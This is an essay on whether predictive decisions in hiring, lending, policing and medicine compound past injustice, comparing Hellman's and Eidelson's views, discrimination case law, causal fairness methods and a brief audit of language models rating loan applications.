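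The third mechanism is stigma, a mark that lowers a person in other people's eyes. It leads observers to interpret ambiguous evidence unfavourably and weakens public sympathy. Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones. The two epidemics differed in other ways, so the contrast illustrates the mechanism without showing how much stigma affected the responses.

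Gender works somewhat differently, because women don't live apart from men and families don't pass on sex as they do race. But stereotypes, and people's reactions to them, still help keep women in lower-status jobs.

None of these mechanisms depends on how the pattern began. If a run of bad harvests two centuries ago had left one racial group poorer, employers today could draw the same inferences and neighbours could suffer the same shared losses. Eidelson concludes that his case for changing the pattern would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. But someone who thinks that past wrongs also call for correction has a further reason to change the actual pattern, and that reason would not apply if bad harvests had caused it.

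The harvest case might also soon involve injustice. If turning people away because of their race wrongs them, the first employers to use race as a guide would commit injustices, and Hellman's principle would then begin to protect their victims.

### The best people and the best bets

Even an employer that knew how well every applicant would perform would hire few people from disadvantaged groups, because worse opportunities leave people less prepared. Real employers have to predict performance, and Eidelson argues that this makes the exclusion worse. Members of a disadvantaged group who would excel tend to look less promising beforehand, because they have less in common with other excellent workers and more in common with weaker ones.

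Suppose 100 applicants would do excellent work, 80 from an advantaged group and 20 from a disadvantaged one. The employer hires everyone with a degree from a well-known university. Three-quarters of the excellent applicants in the advantaged group have such a degree, but only a quarter of those in the disadvantaged group do. The employer therefore hires 60 excellent workers from the advantaged group and 5 from the disadvantaged group. The disadvantaged group makes up 20 per cent of the excellent applicants but only about 8 per cent of the excellent workers hired.

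Better evidence, such as a week's trial at the job, could shrink this extra loss by revealing talent equally well in both groups. But it would at best restore the 20 per cent, which may itself be low because of unequal schooling. Eidelson's objection would still apply, which is why he regrets the emphasis on "algorithmic fairness" in the literature on predictive systems. He thinks the case against discrimination never depended much on judging individual merit impartially.

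### Reed, Dothard and discrimination law

Eidelson uses the pattern to explain why discrimination law takes the form it does. Bans on direct discrimination, bans on indirect discrimination, and affirmative action all tend to make employers put more members of certain groups into good positions than they otherwise would. His account also explains why the law protects people by race and sex but gives no general claim to people who went to bad schools. He doesn't say that American judges share this view. According to Clarke's *Scrutinizing Sex* (2025), critics complain that the US Supreme Court treats discrimination as merely classifying people on forbidden grounds and neglects systemic patterns of subordination.

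Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* proposes a two-part test for laws that treat men and women differently. A court should ask whether earlier injustice plausibly explains why sex predicts the trait the state cares about, and if so, whether using sex would compound that injustice. The Virginia Military Institute's refusal to admit women fails the test. Few women wanted to attend, largely because society had taught them that military careers were for men. Separate fitness standards for men and women pass because they probably widen women's opportunities.

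The test has a clear result in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Reed v. Reed* (1971). Sally and Cecil Reed, who had separated, each applied to administer their dead son's estate. Idaho law preferred men when two applicants had an equal claim, so the probate judge appointed Cecil, apparently without comparing their abilities. Hellman thinks the preference compounded women's earlier exclusion from business and finance. Borrowing from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, she argues that in an even more sexist society, sex would predict financial skill better, but the preference would be no easier to justify.

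MacKinnon shows that accuracy isn't enough, but her argument doesn't support Hellman over Eidelson, since the pattern would be worse in a more sexist society too. The Court's reasoning supports neither. The Court held unanimously that preferring one sex merely to avoid hearings was arbitrary, and it didn't discuss why women might have had fewer skills. Eidelson prefers to cite *J.E.B. v. Alabama*, a 1994 decision about excluding jurors by sex, in which the Court condemned discrimination that serves to "ratify and perpetuate" stereotypes. That concern is about future effects, so it applies even if the person excluded suffered nothing earlier.

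The two views differ on Alabama's former requirement that prison guards be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Dianne Rawlinson, a correctional psychology graduate whom the state rejected for weighing too little, challenged both minimums in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Together, the minimums excluded about 41 per cent of American women. The trial court found that they excluded less than 1 per cent of men, although the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the separate height and weight statistics implied between 2.35 and 3.63 per cent. Alabama argued that guards needed strength but produced no evidence connecting strength with the minimums, and the Supreme Court ruled against the requirement.

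Because the difference in size is biological, the minimums compound no injustice. This doesn't refute Hellman, who claims only that *some* practices with unequal effects are wrong because they compound injustice. But Eidelson can explain the case directly, since the minimums kept women out of a traditionally male job and so helped preserve the pattern. The European Court of Justice similarly decided in 2017 that a minimum height of 1.7 metres for joining the Greek police indirectly discriminated against women, according to *Indirect discrimination* (2017), by the law firm Birketts.

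Rawlinson lost on a second point when the U.S. Supreme Court let Alabama reserve for men the jobs that involved close contact with inmates in its violent, understaffed male maximum-security prisons. Women could compete equally for only about a quarter of the guard jobs. Eidelson's reason also counts against this restriction, but one would have to weigh it against the danger.

Hellman's account also does not easily explain why the Supreme Court struck down a Mississippi nursing school's women-only admissions policy after a man sued. Hellman suggests that men who wanted to be nurses may also have suffered from the belief that nursing was women's work. Alternatively, a man harmed by a rule might be entitled to challenge it because it entrenches an injustice to other people. This alternative no longer requires the rule to compound a wrong to the person it excludes, which brings her closer to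 Eidelson. He could explain the decision simply by saying that more male nurses would weaken the stereotype.

Neither account matches the law completely. The Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to give veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs, although the armed forces had excluded many women who might otherwise have qualified. Both accounts count against that preference, and Hellman concludes that the law should change. Discrimination law can also serve several purposes, so Eidelson's better explanation of *Dothard* doesn't show that compounding an injustice is morally unimportant.

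### What the pattern leaves out

On Eidelson's account, discrimination law gives people rights because their fates are tied to the larger social problem of patterned inequality, and helping them improves the pattern. His concern about that inequality doesn't depend on any wrong to the applicant.

Suppose Aliyah is Black, and the employer rejects her for her poor arithmetic but hires a Black applicant from a rich family. The racial pattern may be no worse than if the employer had hired Aliyah, so a concern with that pattern gives her no complaint. Nor does it give a claim to a white classmate who learned just as little. Eidelson would accept this. He thinks some people outside the law's protection are just as badly off, or have suffered serious wrongs, and he relies on other moral reasons, such as prioritarian regard, to explain what others owe them.

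The pattern does little to explain why charging Amy more for insurance seems unfair, either. Women suffer most domestic violence, so charging victims more slightly widens the gap between the sexes. But if men suffered abuse just as often, the higher price might not affect any pattern of race or gender, and it would seem no fairer to Amy. Eidelson relies here on his separate argument that the insurer appears to accept the abuse.

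In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether group disadvantages are unjust in themselves. In one of his examples, a language test keeps immigrants out of humanities courses, so they study law, medicine and engineering instead and end up better off than everyone else. It's hard to see an injustice to them overall, even though the test puts them at a disadvantage in one area.

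Averages can mislead as well. He imagines one rule that gives the richest 5 per cent of men 490 units of benefit each and the other men 90, and another that gives every man 100. The second rule lowers men's average from 110 to 100 but leaves 95 per cent of them better off. He also raises the *levelling-down objection*, which is that a gap between groups can close because the better-off group loses and nobody gains, and this does not seem to be an improvement.

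Eidelson has a good reply, because he cares about a pattern only for its effects on individuals. If the immigrants' absence from the humanities creates no stereotype and isolates nobody, he has little reason to object. He can also prefer the rule that helps nineteen men in twenty. But his reply means that a gap in average income or hiring rates doesn't by itself show how much harm a pattern does.

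*The Currency of Racial Justice* (2025) argues that only right-libertarian foundations can plausibly support racial equality as a distinctive economic aim, rather than an implication of more general egalitarian principles. Eidelson can largely avoid this broader challenge, because he wants to break the racial pattern for the sake of general aims such as equal opportunity and less misery. But his position depends on the empirical claim that inequality along racial lines sets back those aims more than equally severe inequality that isn't. It also depends on the remedy working. If relaxed lending rules left many borrowers worse off, for example, his argument could favour the stricter rules.

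### Bottlenecks

Failing one employer's arithmetic test matters less if other employers use different tests. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin uses the term *bottleneck* for a decision point that controls access to later opportunities. As Jain and colleagues explain, a bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects and the more strictly it limits access, which can range from a weak preference to an absolute bar. Its legitimacy is a separate matter and depends on how well one can justify the way it allocates opportunities. In the warrior society, the contest at sixteen is as severe as a bottleneck can be, because no one can get any of the society's best goods without passing it.

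If this society raised all its children from birth in identical warrior academies, parents could no longer give their own children better training, but a clumsy child with a gift for writing would still have no way to succeed. Fishkin would have the society value more kinds of work, open more routes into each, and give more people the authority to decide who gets in.

Jain and colleagues describe patterned inequality as a problem of severe bottlenecks, because accurate predictions favour already privileged people in one decision after another. They see a related danger when the employers that dominate an industry use the same model or similar data. Those employers may then all reject an applicant whom the model underrates.

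The employer might keep its arithmetic test but also hire some people through paid trials, and a regulator might discourage a whole industry from relying on one vendor's score. Neither remedy follows directly from Hellman's principle or Eidelson's argument. These measures could help people whose disadvantages don't follow race or gender, but they wouldn't necessarily change the pattern of inequality, because ten different tests can all reward the same expensive schooling.

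### Fair procedures and just outcomes

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) separates the fairness of a scoring procedure from the justice of its results. He argues that a procedure treats people equally if each of its predictions is correct equally often in every group, which is to say that the groups have the same *predictive values*.

Suppose a lender refuses 100 of the 1,000 applicants in one group and 400 of the 1,000 in another. In both groups, half of those it refuses would have defaulted, and 5 per cent of those it accepts do. The lender passes Hinsch's test, but it refuses 5.5 per cent of the people in the first group who would have repaid (50 of 905) and 26 per cent of those in the second (200 of 770).

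Many researchers treat equality in this second kind of error rate as an equally good standard of fairness, and conclude that a scoring system usually can't be fair in every sense when groups default at different rates. Hinsch disagrees. He thinks predictive values give a better estimate of a person's risk of wrongful refusal, because the lender knows whom it has classed as a bad risk but not who would have repaid. By his standard, a test of ability that predicts women's performance less reliably than men's is unfair to women.

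Hinsch treats the 26 per cent as a question of *distributive justice*, which has two requirements. The burden on each person must be proportionate, including for the most disadvantaged, whom a refusal may hurt more than others. The burdens must also be compatible with a just distribution across society. Hinsch finds it puzzling to call a procedure unfair to a group if it is fair to every member. But he suggests that justice requires proportional representation among senior managers and politicians, because their decisions affect everyone and are shaped by their interests and experience.

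Hinsch and Eidelson thus agree that selection can be fair to each applicant and produce an objectionable pattern. Neither gives weight to the origin of a particular applicant's disadvantage. Aliyah complains that the employer is extending what her school did to her. That could be true even if the test predicts her work perfectly and people like her are well represented among managers. Under Hinsch's scheme, she could argue that the burden on her is disproportionate, but only because of how badly it affects her now.

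### Whether both reasons can hold

One can accept both Hellman's reason and Eidelson's. Hellman agrees that racially patterned inequality is harmful and that people have a reason not to entrench it, but she denies that this fully explains the unease about accurate predictions. She also considers a forward-looking version of the anti-compounding principle, which she credits to Eidelson, as part of a duty to ensure that society is structured fairly. Eidelson, by contrast, thinks that once we have counted the pattern, the priority owed to the worse off and what a decision expresses, the cause of a person's disadvantage adds nothing.

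The two reasons often favour the same action, as when discrimination has damaged a Black applicant's employment record. They conflict if an employer with one job left must choose between two equally qualified applicants, Aliyah's white classmate and the wealthy African immigrant. Hellman's principle favours the classmate if he would lose the job because of his poor schooling, while concern about the racial pattern favours the immigrant. Someone who accepts both reasons has to decide which matters more here, and neither Hellman nor Eidelson explains how to weigh them against each other.

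Eidelson's reason also depends more on the size of the organisation than Hellman's does. A bookshop with a single vacancy has almost no effect on a country's pattern of employment, so Eidelson's reason applies most strongly to legislators, large employers and the firms that supply them with hiring software. Hellman's applies fully to the bookshop, which can add as much to the harm of Aliyah's schooling as a large company could.

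## Knowing whether injustice caused the pattern

The bookshop that rejects Aliyah compounds an injustice only if her school is the reason she can't do the arithmetic. Her test result doesn't show why she failed. A model that predicts job performance doesn't show this either, because it only has to find features that correlate with good work. Hellman's principle is about causes, so applying it requires information that the model doesn't provide.

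*Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a mortgage lender whose model predicts default accurately. One applicant is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. A couple live in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting road nearby. Another applicant has had no such disadvantages but is just as likely to default, and the model treats them all alike. Injustice is a *confounder* here, meaning that it affects both the features the lender sees, such as a postcode, and the risk of default, and so makes them correlate. While the injustice lasts, the postcode keeps predicting default, so the lender can't tell from the model's accuracy that injustice is involved.

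Some of these connections to injustice are hard to guess. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a lender discovering that a neighbourhood's average temperature improves its predictions. Formerly redlined areas tend to be hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees.

### Acting on the best evidence

As with Aliyah's employer, Hellman thinks the best available evidence of injustice is enough to give a reason not to compound it, though the reason weakens as injustice becomes less likely. She applies this to the lender that uses income to predict repayment. People disagree about why women earn less than men, but Hellman finds it plausible that employers' discrimination explains part of the gap. Women's choice of lower-paid fields may explain another part, but she thinks this part could also stem from injustice, if society steers women into those fields or pays less for work that many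 women do. She accepts that all this is supposition, but thinks it is enough to give the lender a reason not to compound the injustice.

Researchers can sometimes trace a pattern to earlier discrimination. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) point out that economists often measure only the direct effect of a person's group on a decision, which misses the effects of discrimination in other decisions. They used an "iterated audit", an experiment that follows discrimination through several rounds of hiring. They report that racial discrimination was greater against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for them to get the experience that would have greatly improved their later chances. An employer who simply prefers experienced applicants may therefore pass on the effects of earlier employers' discrimination. This evidence makes it more likely that a Black applicant's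 short CV reflects discrimination, but it doesn't show which applicants would otherwise have had longer ones.

Many patterns have mixed causes. Suppose a lender requires an income of $40,000 and estimates that pay discrimination has cost each woman who applies between $1,000 and $5,000 a year, with every amount in that range equally likely. If a woman earns $38,000, the probability that discrimination cost her at least the $2,000 she needs to qualify is three-quarters. The probability that she would have qualified without discrimination falls to a quarter if she earns $36,000 and to zero if she earns $34,000. The lender needs to know how likely it is that injustice made the difference to this applicant, rather than what share of the overall pay gap is unjust. That probability is highest for people who only just miss the threshold.

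More data can't settle every dispute about whether injustice caused a pattern, because some of these disputes are moral. Two people might agree on how a woman's upbringing led her to become a nursery teacher and still disagree about whether anyone wronged her. If the lender is 90 per cent sure that society steered her into the job, but only 50 per cent sure that such steering is unjust, the probability that she was unjustly steered into it is 45 per cent. Hellman discusses only doubt about the facts, but her reasoning seems to extend to moral doubt.

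### What a causal diagram can show

Computer scientists have developed methods for reasoning about causes in predictive systems. They begin with a diagram in which an arrow means that changing one thing would change the next. A simple one for Darnell is:

race → discrimination by employers → income → repayment

Each arrow also needs an estimate of the size of its effect. Suppose that men in Darnell's line of work would earn $35,000 on average without discrimination, that discrimination lowers a Black man's salary by $6,000, and that each extra $1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk of default by one percentage point. Darnell earns $31,000. As before, his risk is 20 per cent and the lender refuses anyone above 15 per cent.

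Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In slightly simplified symbols:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here *a* is the person's actual race, *a′* is any other race, *x* stands for the person's other recorded features, and Ŷ(a′) is the decision the person would have received with race *a′*. The equation requires every possible decision *y* to be as probable with race *a′* as with race *a*.

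Checking this for Darnell takes three steps. The first is to infer what else affects his pay. The model predicts that a Black man will earn $29,000, so something else about Darnell, perhaps skill, must account for his extra $2,000. The second is to change his race in the diagram, which removes the discrimination. The third is to recalculate whatever that change affects. Darnell would earn $37,000, his risk would be 14 per cent, and the lender would accept him, so refusing him is not counterfactually fair.

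Kusner and colleagues draw a similar diagram, in which race affects default through employment and some employers are prejudiced. They conclude that a lender could foresee every default and still fail their test. The simplest way to pass is to rely only on things that race doesn't affect, which in their diagram include the applicant's qualifications. This would be little help to Aliyah, who lacks qualifications because of injustice.

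Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of a protected trait as suspect. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, think some of these effects are fair. For example, the University of California, Berkeley, once rejected female applicants for graduate study more often than male ones because women applied more often to departments that turned most people away, and they consider that effect of sex fair. They define a decision as fair if changing the person's sex or race only *along the unfair paths* in the diagram would not have changed the decision. In a simple linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the effects of its arrows, so discrimination adds six points to Darnell's score. Their method subtracts those six points and keeps everything else the lender knows about him. The corrected score of 14 no longer estimates his risk, since he still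 earns $31,000 and about one in five applicants like him will default.

To use this method, someone must first decide which paths are unfair. Sometimes that is easy. *SPARC* (2024) gives the example of a disease that occurs mainly in one sex, which a medical model should take into account. It is harder for the women in Hellman's lending example. Suppose a woman earns $7,000 less than a comparable man, $3,000 of it because her employer pays women less for the same work and $4,000 because she entered a lower-paid field. The diagram doesn't show how much the method should credit her with. The amount is $3,000 if only the unequal pay is unfair, but all $7,000 if society unjustly steered her into that field.

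The diagram may also be wrong or incomplete. Chiappa and Gillam note that simple methods such as regression can't isolate the effect of a path if, for example, an unrecorded factor affects both income and repayment. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that variants of counterfactual fairness can't be applied directly without information about race. A lender that keeps race out of its records to avoid discriminating therefore makes it harder to find out how far injustice explains its scores. This is one of Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's main objections to leaving race out.

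Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that two causal models can fit the same data and agree about the result of every experiment, yet disagree about which predictions are counterfactually fair. Suppose half of Black applicants earn $25,000 and half earn $37,000, and that without discrimination half would earn $31,000 and half $43,000. In one model, everyone loses $6,000. In another, those who earn $25,000 would have earned $43,000, and those who earn $37,000 would have earned $31,000. No study can observe the same person's salary both with and without discrimination, so no study can rule out either model. A lender that accepts everyone who earns over $35,000 treats every Black applicant fairly under the first model and unfairly under the second. The second model is far-fetched, because discrimination against a group seldom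 raises its members' pay, but milder versions of the problem are plausible.

### Whether race is a switch

These methods are used to ask what would have happened to Darnell if he had been white. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that answering this requires choosing which imagined worlds to consider and deciding which is closest to ours. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the question rests on a mistake about what race and sex are.

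Causal diagrams rely on *modularity*, the assumption that one arrow can be changed without changing the others. This makes sense only if a person's sex or race is separate from its supposed effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. A diagram could show being Catholic as a cause of going to Mass on Sundays. But if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion, because the Mass is part of what makes it Catholicism rather than a separate effect of it.

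Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about Berkeley, which accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, although the gap disappeared within departments. The usual diagram treats choice of department as a separate effect of sex. They reply that the association of men with mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be acting unfairly, but this would not be like sex discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the diagram removes what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong by separating sex from its social consequences.

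Hellman can accept much of this. She distinguishes her claim, that injustice causes the correlation between sex and income, from the more controversial claim that being female causes lower income. In Darnell's case, we need to ask what he would have earned as a Black man if employers had treated him fairly. We have to imagine several employers behaving differently, but we don't have to imagine Darnell as white. The objection is stronger against claims about segregation or slavery, since a society without them might not have had the same racial groups.

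Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, also want researchers to look beyond race and sex to conditions such as school funding and pollution. They note that one can improve the schools in a postcode but not the postcode itself. In their US census data, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. These figures don't show that neighbourhoods caused the difference, because people with low incomes also move to cheaper areas. But the approach suits Aliyah's case, because the state underfunded her school based on its location, and it would also cover her white classmate.

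### Patrols and cameras

*Evidence Without Injustice*, by Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, presents a thought experiment that changes the injustice but keeps race the same. It compares the patrol system that relies on past crime records with one that uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When somebody reports a violent crime, the camera system searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. If violent crime really is more common in minority neighbourhoods, because of segregation and a lack of investment, both systems will send more officers there. Innocent residents will then run a greater risk that the police stop, search or even kill them by mistake, but the camera system still seems less unfair.

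Loi and colleagues argue that Hellman's principle can't explain this difference, because it counts against both systems. Each puts the burden of extra policing on people who have already suffered from the unjust conditions behind the crime. Causal definitions of fairness don't help either, because race influences where both systems send officers. The number of mistakes doesn't explain the difference, because the patrol system would still seem worse if the police demanded enough evidence before acting on crime records that both systems made mistakes equally often. Prediction itself can't be the problem, because it is reasonable for police to send officers to a large event before anything has happened.

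Their own explanation is the *counterfactual independence test*. The first step is to work out why a piece of evidence bears on the outcome, and whether that mechanism is part of an injustice. If it is, the second step is to check whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without that injustice. Past crime predicts future crime in some neighbourhoods because redlining and segregation led to disinvestment, poor schools, unemployment and concentrated poverty. Without that history, crime would probably be spread more evenly and crime records would be a poor guide, so they fail the test. Camera footage passes because a camera would record a robbery equally well in a just society.

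The test depends on what caused the pattern in the data, so the same kind of data can pass in one place and fail in another. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station pass because crowds make theft easier in any society. Records of a series of break-ins on one block over several nights also pass when they are used to predict another break-in there.

Evidence that fails the test can still be useful. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution in using it *punitively*, to impose burdens or sanctions, but think its origin in injustice strengthens the case for using it *supportively*. A city could use the crime records to decide where to install better street lighting or pay for mediators. When evidence passes, the test gives no reason to prefer either use. Police can use a blood alcohol reading to punish a driver, and a clinic can use it to offer counselling.

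Hellman's definition of compounding explains part of this asymmetry. Street lights add nothing to the harm of segregation, so installing them doesn't compound it. But the anti-compounding principle only gives reasons *against* actions, so explaining why past injustice should count in favour of the lights requires something like a duty to repair injustice. It can also be hard to tell the two kinds of use apart, since the same patrol may wrongly stop a resident one evening and prevent a robbery the next.

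Loi and colleagues don't claim that the cameras are better overall, since cameras may raise worse problems of privacy and consent. They admit that we can't observe a world without structural injustice, but they think reasonable confidence is enough. Witnesses could surely still identify suspects in a just society. They think a postcode would probably no longer predict creditworthiness if there were no residential segregation or racial stratification.

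The postcode example is less certain than Loi and colleagues suggest. Even without racism, people with higher incomes might live in more expensive areas, and a postcode would still be evidence about credit. Whether it passes their test depends on how equal incomes would be in a just society, and people who agree that redlining was wrong disagree about that. Evidence can also keep part of its value without the injustice. Suppose violent crime is five times as likely in the areas flagged by the records as elsewhere, and would be one and a half times as likely without the injustice. Loi and colleagues seem to count this as a failure because the records' value depends partly on unjust policies, but the records would still be informative without those policies.

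### Three patients

Loi and colleagues also apply the test to an algorithm that helps a hospital decide who should get a scarce or expensive drug. The algorithm predicts that the drug will work less well for three patients. The first has a genetic variant that affects how the body processes the drug. The second has type 2 diabetes, partly because of unjustly poor access to healthy food and preventive care, and the diabetes makes the drug less effective. The third has a low income and unstable housing, and people in that position often miss appointments or have nowhere suitable to store medicine.

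The evidence about the first two patients passes the test, because the gene and the diabetes would interfere with the drug in any society. The evidence about the third fails, because low income and unstable housing would not predict worse results in a society with equal access to care. Loi and colleagues accept that refusing the drug to either the second or the third patient would compound an injustice, but they find the refusal harder to defend in the third case. The hospital could make the drug work for the third patient by providing transport or help with housing, but no such help would make it work as well for the patient with diabetes.

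They are probably right about what the hospital should do, but the availability of help may explain this better than the test does. If a cheap supplement restored the drug's full effect in people with diabetes, the hospital should surely offer it before refusing the drug, even though the evidence about diabetes would still pass the test.

### Refining the principle or replacing it

Using the test alone would replace Hellman's principle with a narrower one. The test covers her direct case, since sex fails if it predicts creditworthiness only because employers underpay women. But it doesn't cover the indirect case, in which injustice affects who has the proxy. People with low incomes would find it harder to repay loans in any society with unequal incomes, so Darnell's income seems to pass. Aliyah's poor arithmetic passes too, because a bookseller who can't add up will make mistakes at the till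 whatever her school was like.

The results are closer to Eidelson's view that the problem is exploiting an unjust pattern. Both the test and his view separate Amy's insurer and the employer that rejects the wealthy immigrant from Aliyah's employer and the state that uses a personality test. For example, abuse predicts Amy's death because her abuser may attack her again, so the prediction fails if we imagine that violence away.

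The test could instead refine Hellman's principle by helping to determine the reason's weight. It could account for how closely an actor relies on an injustice, which the formula λqh leaves out. Amy's insurer would then have a weightier reason to hesitate than Aliyah's employer, if the harm and the probability of injustice were the same. The principle would count against both policing systems, but more heavily against the patrols. This refinement fits what Loi and colleagues say about the second and third patients, and it keeps Hellman's concern for Darnell and Aliyah. Anyone who thinks those two have a complaint should prefer it to the test alone.

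### The duty of caution

A loan officer may have to decide how to treat an applicant before anyone has worked out what injustice caused. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that she is negligent if she bases that decision only on an algorithm's output, without considering whether the output should settle the matter. She can be negligent even if her decision turns out to be right. She can't tell from a high risk score alone whether to refuse the loan, offer it on different terms or look for another way to help.

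They suggest that she ask what options she has, how badly each would affect this applicant, and whether her own biases might distort her judgement. If she is reasonably certain that injustice has disadvantaged one of two applicants with the same score, she should offer that applicant a more lenient rate. If she is unsure, she should suspend judgement, look for more information, and meanwhile, as a general rule, give the applicant the benefit of the doubt.

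This advice differs from Hellman's when the evidence is weak. If the loan officer thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that injustice explains an applicant's poor record, Hellman's reason against refusing is much weaker than if the officer were certain. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach treat her uncertainty itself as grounds for leniency. They assume that people's biases more often match existing injustices than oppose them, so hasty decisions will tend to hurt those who are already disadvantaged. That gives the officer good reason to distrust her first impression, but less reason to lend to someone who will probably default, since a failed loan could leave the borrower worse off than a refusal.

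Injustice is so widespread that a duty of caution might seem to stop the lender from deciding anything. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that procedural injustice on a massive scale is much worse than inefficiency, and that people can act while suspending judgement. The lender could approve more loans to disadvantaged groups, for example, or treat its refusals as open to revision.

They accept that gathering information has drawbacks, including loss of privacy. Darnell may not want to tell a lender about every job he failed to get. The lender can intrude less by asking only when the answer might change its decision. It doesn't need to ask the woman who earns $34,000 about her employers, because it estimates that she would have earned less than $40,000 even without discrimination.

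## Lending

Darnell's lender stopped using income to predict repayment because it wanted to avoid passing on discrimination in pay. But the three predictors it adopted instead, credit history, health and marital status, probably reflected the same discrimination. Hellman invented these predictors to illustrate the problem, and thinks real lenders are more likely to try rent and utility payments, or perhaps education and occupation. Discrimination could affect those too. A man whom employers keep turning down may fall behind on his rent, settle for a different occupation, or attend a two-year community college instead of a four-year college. Lenders may also have damaged his credit record by selling him predatory loans.

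The new predictors resemble the old one because borrowers need money to repay a loan, so most things that predict repayment are related to how much money people have. Hellman advises explicitly directing the algorithm to look for predictors that also narrow the gap between groups. If such predictors exist, this requirement should reduce accuracy only slightly. Hellman takes a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the lender risked compounding a lot of injustice. That inference needs another step, because the fall shows only that the most useful predictors differ between groups, and the differences may have several causes.

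New data can help Nicole more than Darnell. Her credit file is thin, so the lender knows little about her. If she has paid her rent on time for eight years, a lender that looks at rent payments will learn that she is a safer borrower than most people with thin files. Darnell's problem is his low salary, which leaves him less money for mortgage payments, and a more detailed record may only confirm this.

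### Redlining and later borrowers

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US government agency, graded city neighbourhoods by the risk of lending there and marked the lowest grade in red on its maps. Daniel Aaronson and colleagues (2021) studied the maps' effects by comparing neighbourhoods on either side of the boundaries between grades. The two sides often differed before the agency drew the maps, so the researchers used statistical methods to find fairer comparisons. They also compared cities just above and just below the population at which the agency made a map. Both approaches suggest that the maps reduced home ownership and house values in later decades.

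*Evidence Without Injustice* cites this study as causal evidence, along with research that found worse health in formerly redlined areas. The health finding is a correlation, so redlining may not be the cause, but health is one of the predictors that count against Darnell.

Some economic historians doubt that these maps mattered so much. Price Fishback and colleagues have argued that the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, was already avoiding Black borrowers and inner-city neighbourhoods before the maps existed. Which agency was at fault makes little difference for Nicole's lender, because on either account somebody unjustly kept families like hers out of the mortgage market.

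Past exclusion affects present credit partly through home ownership, as it did in Nicole's family. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an American consumer group, reports that the gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. Differences in pay, family structure and where people live also affect that gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of redlining.

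None of this gives the lender a value of *q*, the probability that injustice explains one applicant's disadvantage. The map studies estimate average effects on places. An applicant who moved to a redlined district last year has lost nothing from its history, but one whose grandparents left it in 1960 with no house to sell may have lost a great deal.

### What race-blind underwriting leaves in place

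Most American mortgage lenders use automated underwriting, in which software checks an application against rules and statistical estimates of risk. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data on mortgage applications to compare lenders' decisions with these systems' recommendations. The systems didn't use race, but they were less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their income or the value of the home.

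The risk factors in the researchers' data explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. One or two percentage points remained, and the researchers showed that risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of that. Little of the gap therefore seems to come from loan officers treating equally risky applicants differently. Most of it comes from differences in applicants' records, and the study doesn't try to explain how those differences arose, which is Hellman's question.

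*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, by contrast, reports gaps in access to mortgages between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even when they dealt with the same officer at the same bank. The two findings may be compatible, since borrowers who look identical in one dataset can differ in ways that another dataset records. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller but the gaps in cost were slightly larger. Lenders that automate may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the software isn't necessarily the cause.

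### Language models as loan officers

Researchers have also tested how general-purpose language models would decide loan applications. In the largest recent test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) paired each of 12 unnamed credit files with 40 names that suggest the applicant's race and sex, making 480 applications. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications, approved or refused them, and ranked them four at a time. The researchers did the same for hiring and medical triage, sending 40,726 requests in all.

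None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The models approved about 56 per cent of the loan applications. When they ranked candidates, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about 0.11 of a place, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race in the study.

The test could have missed small effects. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models ranked one minority group 0.067 of a place lower, and in lending Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out only penalties larger than 0.132. Names are also a weak signal of race. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their result doesn't certify any deployed system as fair.

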